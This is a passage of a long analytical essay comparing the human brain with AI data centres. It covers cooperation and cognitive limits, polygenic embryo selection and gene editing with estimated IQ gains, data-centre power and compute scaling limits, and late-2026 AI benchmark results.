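In 1931, the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son. Over nine months, Gua learned to use a spoon and obey spoken requests but never said a word. Her brain held her back, since she had the same surroundings as the boy, whereas the engineer's twin lacked only the surroundings. Chollet is right that surroundings explain most of the difference between people in different centuries, because their brains are so alike, but it doesn't follow that a better brain would make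 little difference.

Cooperation might also let people manage with smaller brains, as DeSilva and colleagues suggested when they tried to explain why brains shrank after the Ice Age. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) explored this idea with simulated creatures in *Shrunken Social Brains?* Pairs that could hear each other, with two nerve cells each, produced activity about as complex as that of solitary creatures with three. But the solitary creatures received no signals, and the simulation selected for complex activity rather than for solving any problem. The study shows that signals from a partner can stimulate a tiny network, but it doesn't show that company can replace human brain tissue.

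### Truths beyond human grasp

Groups can solve problems too large for any one member. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Their proof fills more than 10,000 pages, which is more than almost anyone could hold in mind. They announced it complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which two of them closed in 2004 with a further 1,200 pages.

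Somebody still had to understand each page of that proof. A group thinks only through its members, who each keep about four items in working memory and talk to one another at a few dozen bits a second at most. If a problem divides into pieces that fit these limits, more people and more time will help. If it requires someone to see a thousand connected facts at once, any number of people might fail to solve it. Clear examples are hard to name because we can't easily tell whether a problem is impossible to divide or nobody has found a way to divide it yet.

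The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to some truths because its ways of forming concepts can never produce the concept it would need. A rat cannot understand prime numbers, however long it lives and however many other rats help it. Humans also evolved, so McGinn saw no reason to expect our concepts to cover everything. His main example was how the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness by looking inward and the brain through the senses, and neither method reveals anything about the other's subject. He thought we might have no way to form the concept that connects the two.

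Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails. A rat doesn't wonder about prime numbers, because it can't understand the question, let alone the answer. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and language lets them build new concepts out of old ones without any obvious limit. Physicists already work with spaces of many dimensions that nobody can picture.

Dennett's objection weakens McGinn's example more than his general claim. People may understand a question and still be unable to answer it, and if there are questions no human could ask, we wouldn't notice that they were missing. But McGinn's argument does little to support Jastrow's. It concerns the kinds of concepts a mind can form, and a brain twice the size that formed the same kinds would be closed to the same truths.

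## Embryo selection and gene editing: changing the brain on purpose

Parents can now pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. This selection does not depend on who has more children, unlike the natural evolution that Jastrow assumed would limit how fast the human brain could improve. The likely gain is a few IQ points per child. Methods that might achieve much more do not yet work in people, and with any of these methods the child still takes years to grow up.

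### How parents choose an embryo

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilization (IVF). The woman takes hormones for about ten days so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, and an embryologist fertilizes them with sperm in a laboratory dish and lets them grow for five or six days. The embryologist then biopsies each embryo, removing a few cells from the outer layer that would form the placenta, and freezes the embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, as geneticists do for adults. The parents pick an embryo, and the clinic thaws it and places it in the womb. If it fails to implant, they can try their next choice.

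Nobody changes the embryo's DNA. The parents are choosing among children they could have had anyway.

### What the best of five is worth

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos, the accuracy of the score and how much siblings differ:

gain = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the general population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula halves R² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among children of the same parents. The rest is between families, so choosing among one couple's embryos can't make use of it. The multiplier k is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch typically stands above the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

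Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. With that score, the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.0215, or 2.2 points. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, so the highest predicted IQ would be 1.16 × 2.2 = 2.6 points above the embryos' average. The team's simulations of embryos from real DNA gave a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

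Five years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman had estimated a much larger gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). By the formula above, a score would have to explain half of all the variation in IQ to separate embryos that well. Their figure doesn't conflict with the later one, because they were estimating what selection could do with an accurate score, which nobody had in 2014. Even so, they expected selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

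The gain from embryo selection depends partly on how accurate a genetic score could become. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, starts from studies of unrelated people, in which common variants explain at least 33% of the variation in intelligence. A score that explained 33% would allow a gain of about 9 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The geneticist Sasha Gusev prefers a 2022 study of siblings. In his blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he takes 14% from that study as the most a score could ever explain, which limits the gain to about 6 points.

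Gusev's figure is the better guide because scores based on unrelated people partly reflect family circumstances, which a couple's embryos, as siblings, would share. His figure may be somewhat low, since random error in short intelligence tests hides part of the genetic effect.

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from ten embryos to a thousand about doubles it, or multiplies it by 1.7 according to an approximate formula used by Karavani and colleagues. Clinics also lose embryos to freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, so the embryo with the highest score often doesn't become a child. When Branwen allowed for such losses in two groups of patients, the estimated gain from a 2016 polygenic score fell from about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

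### What the companies claim

Several American companies now sell polygenic scores for embryos. One of them, Herasight, offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. The founder of a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced in September 2026 that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

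The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from testing is half as large. The estimated gain in the company's own white paper is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The table compares this with the other estimates, using the same formula for each.

| Source of the accuracy figure | Variation explained | Best of five | Best of ten |
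|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, a working score in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gusev, the most any score could explain | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus, its own score in 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Branwen, an upper limit from unrelated people | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, an accurate future score | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

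Nucleus therefore claims to have passed Gusev's ceiling, partly because it corrected for measurement error. The company tested its genetic score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, using the Biobank's two-minute reasoning test, and adjusted the result upwards for the test's low reliability. If it assumed a reliability of about 0.65, the score explains roughly 12% of the variation in the actual test results.

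The adjustment is reasonable, but it should also apply to Gusev's ceiling, which would rise from 14% to about 22%. A score that explains 19% would then capture nearly 90% of what it could, yet Nucleus claims to capture only 62% of the common genetic variation. Either the ceiling from the sibling study is too low or the company's accuracy figure is too high, and outside researchers would need to test the score to find out which.

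Even if the 19% is right, the score would be higher for the more intelligent of two siblings only about 64% of the time. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening in clinics, calling it "nascent and unproven".

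Nobody has checked the predictions against children born from screened embryos. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models. The first child born after polygenic screening was born in 2020, so an adult IQ test is more than ten years away. The nearest substitute is a study of 28 large families whose children had already grown up. The child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Guessing would be expected to pick the tallest child in three or four families. But the score for height was several times as accurate as the one for intelligence.

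Small average gains in IQ can still matter at the extremes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a test that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. If everyone gained 7 IQ points, the share of people scoring at least 130 would rise from one in 44 to one in 16. That would nearly triple a child's chance of admission if MIT simply required an IQ of 130.

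### Ten generations in a dish

Embryo selection would be far more powerful if each generation did not have to grow up before the next round. Shulman and Bostrom described a way to avoid this wait, called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. They suggested each round might take six months or less. At today's gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos, ten rounds would in theory add 30 points in five years. *SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

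Chicken breeding shows that repeated selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. When Canadian researchers raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. But breeders weighed their chickens in every generation, so they could correct their mistakes. In iterated embryo selection, no embryo grows up until the last round, so errors in the genetic score would accumulate unnoticed. Each round would also separate more of the score's markers from the nearby variants that affect the trait.

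The method also needs eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan grew mouse eggs entirely in a dish and bred healthy, fertile pups from them, though only about 3% of the embryos became pups. This has proved harder with human cells. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and got the nuclei to discard about half their chromosomes. About 9% of the resulting eggs developed for six days after fertilization, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. That technique uses one donated egg for each egg it makes, so it can't supply the large numbers that selection requires. No published experiment seems to have run repeated rounds of embryo selection this way, even in mice.

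The children might not appeal to many parents either. A laboratory would have to start with many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them.

### Editing many variants at once

Editing would add useful variants that neither parent has. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post by advocates, argues for editing because the gains from selection level off quickly. It puts them at about 6 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos and 11.5 when choosing from two hundred.

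Gene editing requires more knowledge than embryo selection. A genetic score can rank embryos by markers even if no one knows which nearby variants affect the brain, but an edit has to change one of those variants to have any effect. The known effects are also tiny. If each correct edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits, and every edit carries some risk of damage elsewhere in the DNA. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, consider editing many variants as a form of medicine. Diseases in which a few variants have large effects are easier targets than intelligence.

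Scientists have made dozens of edits at once in animals. In 2015 George Church's laboratory at Harvard disabled all 62 copies of a virus in the DNA of pig cells, and two years later his colleagues reported live piglets from a similar experiment. The copies were nearly identical, so the same molecular guides worked on all of them, but variants linked to intelligence lie in different places and would need separate guides.

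Human embryos often fail to repair cuts to their DNA. In 2020, when Dieter Egli's team in New York tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness, about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and some embryos lost a whole chromosome. Newer tools that change single DNA letters without cutting both strands should be safer, but nobody has shown that they can make dozens of changes in a human embryo without harm.

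In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Britain forbids it too, and the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

The law on selection is looser. The United States has no federal ban on choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ. British clinics may not select embryos this way, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients were obtaining their embryos' DNA data and sending it to an American company. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) recommends that governments consider a ban, with a possible later exception for serious adult-onset diseases.

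### Side effects, ancestry and price

Most variants affect more than one trait. According to a press release from AFHU, an American organization that supports the Hebrew University, variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. Branwen is more optimistic and argues that variants for higher intelligence mostly go with better health. Both can be true, because variants that are beneficial on average can still cause particular harms. With a gain of 2.5 IQ points, any side effects should also be small. Ten rounds of selection would magnify them along with the intended change, and might also enlarge the head enough to make birth harder.

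Gusev notes that in one large British study, the effects of a child's own DNA on intelligence tended to point in the opposite direction from the effects associated with the parents' DNA. He suspects hidden errors in the data more than a real conflict between generations. If he is right, the scores contain errors that geneticists do not yet understand.

Scores built from data on Europeans typically lose about two-thirds of their accuracy (R²) in people of African ancestry. With five embryos, that would cut the gain from 2.6 points to 1.5. The gain falls by a smaller proportion than the accuracy because it depends on the square root of R². Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, so its figure of 5 to 7 points may not apply to people of other ancestries.

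Access would be unequal even if the scores worked equally well for everyone. IVF is expensive and unpleasant, and only about 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 were conceived through it. If embryo selection had raised each of those babies' scores by 2.5 IQ points, the average for all American babies born that year would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. Embryo selection could therefore widen the gap between wealthy families and others long before it changed the species' average.

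### Twenty years to grow up

If every couple used embryo selection and gained 2.5 IQ points per generation, average IQ would rise by one standard deviation in six generations, or about 180 years. If the gain were 7 points, as Nucleus claims for ten embryos, it would take a little over 60 years. Both are probably much faster than natural selection, so Jastrow was wrong to assume that human biology could change only at the pace of evolution. People could change their descendants enormously over the million years he allowed for a successor to evolve.

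A child whose parents choose an embryo in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, and will need several more years to become, say, a research scientist. Iterated selection would take even longer, because the laboratory rounds come before the child is born. In the child's first 20 years, computing power growing at Jastrow's rate would increase about 300-fold, and AI companies now replace their best models within months. If machines overtake people before about 2050, genetic enhancement has probably started too late to affect the outcome.

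Brain implants would avoid this delay because surgeons can put them into adults. They already let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but they have not raised general ability, because they mostly restore the brain's input and output and do not improve reasoning.

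## A data centre compared with a brain: which limits machines escape

The owners of a data centre can enlarge it while it is running, which nobody can do to a brain. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, quadrupled its computing capacity between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). No skull limits its size, so it is a good test of Jastrow's claim that computer intelligence has "no natural limit in sight". Silicon frees machines from several of the brain's limits, including those on size and signal speed. But a data centre needs enormous amounts of electricity and data, and its million chips spend part of their time waiting for one another.

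### Enough electricity for 47 million brains

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of chips that train and run AI models. The best-known models are large language models, programs with billions of numbers called parameters. In training, the chips adjust these numbers repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and later until it solves problems well.

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates from satellite images and company filings that the computing equipment in the Colossus 2 data centre can draw 946 megawatts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same power could supply about 47 million brains. But brains need bodies, and a whole person at rest uses about 100 watts, which reduces the number to about 9.5 million people.

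These are estimates of capacity, and a data centre doesn't always run at full power. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the figures in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the number of brains could easily be 34 million or 66 million. Cooling would add 20 to 40%. By November 2026, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed Colossus 2 with a capacity of 1,037 megawatts.

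A data centre is also not a single mind. Three companies use Colossus 2, and each can divide its share among thousands of separate jobs.

### Faster signals and more room

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so a signal needs at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 cm of brain. Light in a glass fibre crosses a kilometre in about 5 microseconds, 1/300 of that time. Switches and software add delays that can be longer than the travel time.

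In *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated how signal speed limits a system's size. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain whose signals travel at 120 metres a second could be at most 60 cm across. A machine that used light could be the size of a dwarf planet.

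Bostrom also pointed out that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about 2 billion cycles. The brain can't do much more than a hundred sequential steps a second, so it has to do many things at once.

Machines' signals are two million times as fast as the brain's, but their advantage in finished work is much smaller. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The advantage is smaller because current models do so much arithmetic. A conventional model with 400 billion parameters needs about 800 billion operations to produce each token, a word or piece of a word.

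### Copies of a trained mind

Copying may matter more than speed. A person's knowledge dies with them, and each child starts again from almost nothing. Once a company has trained a model, it can load the same parameters onto other chips and have thousands of equally skilled copies within hours. The supply of chips and electricity still limits how many copies it can run.

Bostrom imagined a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so each knows what the others have learned. Today's models mostly don't do this. Their parameters usually stay fixed after training, so solving a problem for one customer doesn't make a copy better at helping the next. Developers can collect this experience and train a new version on it, which is slower than Bostrom's hourly exchange but far faster than raising and teaching another generation of people.

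He also expected software to be easier to modify than brains. An engineer can enlarge a model, remove part of it, or undo a bad change, and nobody could ethically do this to a child. But engineers don't know what most of a model's parameters do, so they improve it mainly by training it and seeing what happens.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Jastrow never estimated how much computing a brain does. Carlsmith (2020) tried to in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

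Carlsmith's main method was to count signals. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the contacts between them. If each cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second. A simple model needs about one operation to calculate the effect of each signal. He allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

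As a check, Carlsmith considered image recognition, which both brains and computers can do. One program can sort photographs into 1,000 categories using 10<sup>9</sup> operations a picture. People recognize about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second to keep up. Carlsmith supposed that fully human performance would take 100 times as many, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. Matching the whole brain would then take 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he calls these assumptions "very made-up".

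Other methods widen the range. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives estimates between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>, and one detailed model of a single nerve cell suggests about 10<sup>21</sup> for the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

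Much of the disagreement is about which details of the brain matter. Kaj Sotala cites an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> for running an upload, a digital copy of a particular person's brain. An upload has to reproduce how the brain works, while Carlsmith asked only how much computation would be enough to do the same tasks. Machines might need even less than his figure. He compares his method to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks are enough for a new one, and a different design might use fewer.

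Colossus 2 can perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. The table shows this figure and the 946 megawatts divided by several estimates for one brain.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match | Power for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 220 million | 4 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.2 million | 430 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 22,000 | 43 kilowatts |
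| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 | 430 megawatts |

If matching the brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the brain does the same work as the data centre for about a twentieth of the electricity, but if it takes 10<sup>13</sup>, the data centre is already more efficient. The comparison favours the data centre, because 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> is its peak rate for arithmetic on low-precision numbers. Carlsmith also warns that memory or data transfer often limits a computer before arithmetic does.

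By all but the most extreme estimates, Colossus 2 has more raw computing power than thousands of brains, yet no one has used it to produce as much independent research as thousands of scientists would. Raw computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle, and the quality of the software now matters at least as much.

### What it costs to learn

A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model for 72 days on equipment that could draw 27 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. At full power, that equipment would have used 47 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 13,000 brains use in 20 years.

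Machines also need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo Zero, a program made by DeepMind, played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play only 146,000. Llama learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person who heard or read 20,000 words a day would reach 146 million by the age of 20. Llama's total is about 75,000 times as large.

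Comparing a model's training text with the words a child hears leaves out what the brain inherits. Evolution shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before any child heard a word, whereas a model's parameters start random. A child also learns by seeing and touching. And a language model learns many languages and the contents of far more books than anyone could read, so some of the extra text gives it extra knowledge.

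A thousand people who want to become doctors must each go through medical school, but a company pays to train a model once and then copies it. So although educating one person costs much less than training one model, educating a million people may cost more than training a model and making a million copies.

### Electricity, chips and time to build

The largest machines now face several practical limits. Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 analysis that developers could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, and that electricity would be the first limit they reached.

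Such a run would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's. The researchers expected better chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2 and a longer run by 3, which multiply to 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts when rounded up. The United States generates less than 100 times that much electricity on average. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, should reach only 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, so developers might have to spread a single run across several sites.

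Chips could become the tighter constraint. The computing power used in training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double each year. A share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years. Companies can use fewer chips by training for longer, but few would want to spend years on a model that better methods would soon make obsolete.

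Money also limits this growth. Each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance every year, so growing training compute fivefold a year requires spending to more than triple annually. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of that year will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Few companies could triple that the next year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

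Data centres also take time to build. SpaceXAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to three years for a very large site. Even so, by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### A million chips waiting for one another

A larger brain needs disproportionately more long-distance wiring, and data centres have a similar problem. Suppose a company puts a copy of its model on each of 1,000 groups of chips and trains each copy on different text. After each round of training, the groups must combine their results to keep the copies identical. Each group must receive about two numbers for every parameter, or about 2 trillion numbers a round for a model with a trillion parameters.

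Adding chips doesn't shorten every part of this work, because each round must finish before the next begins, and within the model, each layer of calculations depends on the results of the layer before. The company could use fewer rounds by giving each group more text per round, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model very little.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated where these delays start to matter for a three-month training run. Above about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, chips increasingly sit idle waiting for data. Faster connections could raise that threshold to 10<sup>30</sup>. At about 10<sup>31</sup>, the delays would fill the whole three months, no matter how many chips the company bought.

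If all of Colossus 2 ran for three months at 40% of its peak rate, it would perform 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, already close to the lowest of these thresholds. But the thresholds depend on how engineers design and train models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that models with fewer, wider layers could raise them, if such models learn equally well.

### Running short of text

Ten times the computing is best used to make both the model and its training text about three times as large, since the computing needed is proportional to the product of the two. For a run 5,000 times the size of Llama's, the text would need to grow about 70-fold, from 11 trillion words to nearly 800 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030. Much of that text is too low in quality to be worth training on.

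Developers can show a model the same text several times, add images and video, or have existing models generate new material. Generated text works best where a computer can check it, as in mathematics and programming. It's harder to see how a model could generate reliable facts about, say, an unstudied drug. Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to overcome the shortage of training data.

### What ten times the computing buys

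In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 ÷ D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of computing can remove.

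The largest model in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the paper's formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the computing, divided between a larger model and more text, the loss falls to 1.86, and with a hundred times it falls to 1.81. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5% and then to 16.3%. The second step uses ten times as much computing as the first but reduces the loss by less. Other researchers corrected the formula's constants in 2024, but the corrected formula still shows diminishing returns.

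Developers improve a model's predictions to make it more capable, and a small improvement in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it increases tenfold in about 17 months, and the best models gain 20 points in that time.

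More computing doesn't explain all 20 points. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models that don't do this have gained only 6 points a year, or about 9 for each tenfold increase in computing. The change of method apparently contributed more than the additional chips, and better methods presumably explain some of the remaining 9 points as well. Jastrow's rule of extrapolating intelligence from computing power leaves out these improvements in method.

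### One token at a time

Reasoning models have a bottleneck similar to the one Jastrow complained of in people. A model produces each token by passing information once through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps per token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results, one token after another, and read them back to continue.

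*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, could solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra probably succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models wouldn't reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade, so this limit is loosening quickly.

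A company can also run a thousand copies of a model on different approaches to a problem. That helps when the approaches are independent, but a model must still work through a long proof one line at a time if each line depends on the last.

### What machines could do in late 2026

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it would probably succeed at half of the two-hour tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR can't say how much longer the horizon is, because its current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours.

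The horizon is shorter when a model must succeed more reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to figures from METR's data file in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both estimates have wide margins of error. METR's tasks are well-defined problems in software and related fields that a newcomer could attempt from written instructions. Models do worse on messy tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole piece of work.

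Models have practised programming on a vast scale. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, was designed to test what they can do in unfamiliar surroundings. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which François Chollet co-founded, found that people could solve every game.

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize offers to every model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the more honest one, and it is certainly the fairer one for comparing companies. But the gap also shows a weakness in the model. With the standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, whereas people don't lose their train of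 thought between one move and the next.

When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, it used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This suggests that machines don't always need more examples than people do. A model may need to train on trillions of words before it can learn quickly, but it may then master a new game with less practice than a person. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games, though, and the human players were members of the public with no particular skill at puzzles.

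The quick learning behind the 62.7% result cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have bought about 2,000 human attempts. ARC Prize adds that the electricity to run a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that figure with the $26,000 exaggerates the machine's disadvantage, because the $26,000 pays for much more than electricity.

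ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of life lacks.

### LeCun, Marcus and the case against language models

Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that a child takes in far more data than a language model does. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves deliver 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 50 times as much as the training text of a large language model when he made the argument. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works.

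The figure for the child overstates the useful information, since most of what the eyes send is repetition. And blind children grow up to understand the physical world very well. Still, LeCun may be right about skills such as handling objects, which people seldom describe in words. His argument is weaker for machines in general, because developers can train them on video or put them in robots. LeCun himself favours building a different kind of machine.

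He has also argued that if a model has a small chance of going wrong at every token, a long answer will almost certainly contain an error. Reasoning models have weakened this objection, because they can notice a mistake and go back. METR's results don't fit it very well either. If errors came at a steady rate, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but it managed only about 70 minutes. The failures seem to cluster in certain tasks. METR found that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its limit and always failed at another third.

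That pattern fits the view of the American psychologist Gary Marcus better. He has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In 2022 he wrote that the method was "hitting a wall". Models have improved too much since then for that forecast to be right, and the ARC-AGI-3 games were meant to be new to them. But his complaint about reliability still holds. Models solve some problems perfectly and get others hopelessly wrong, with no warning of which, and an employer would not accept that from an accountant.

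Neither man's argument fully supports Jastrow's critics. If they are right, today's machines lack something that brains have, but nothing suggests that only living tissue could provide it.

### Jastrow's 1990s

Jastrow predicted that silicon would catch up with the brain in the 1990s. The fastest supercomputer at the end of that decade filled around a hundred cabinets and performed about 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, which is below the lowest estimate in the table. Supercomputers first reached 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 2008.

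He was also wrong about the technology. In *Time* he predicted a fifth generation of computers made from "bubble memories and Josephson junctions". Bubble memory stores data as tiny magnetic spots, and Josephson junctions are switches that work only near absolute zero. Manufacturers soon gave up on bubble memory for most uses, and IBM abandoned its Josephson computer project in 1983. Meanwhile, ordinary silicon chips kept improving.

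Jastrow's growth rate was too slow, if anything. It would have multiplied computing power a millionfold in 48 years. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could perform 160 million operations a second, and El Capitan, which became the fastest supercomputer in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>, or about 10 billion times as many. But Jastrow also underestimated how much software mattered, so he expected human-level reasoning about 25 years before computers reached it in some kinds of work.

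Many experts have misjudged how soon machines would match human abilities. According to American Heritage (2001), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon promised machines able to do any human work by 1985. The magazine itself called thinking computers "far off", which was too pessimistic, since within 25 years machines could do programming work that takes a skilled person days. These errors in both directions are a reason to distrust confident dates for the next stage too.

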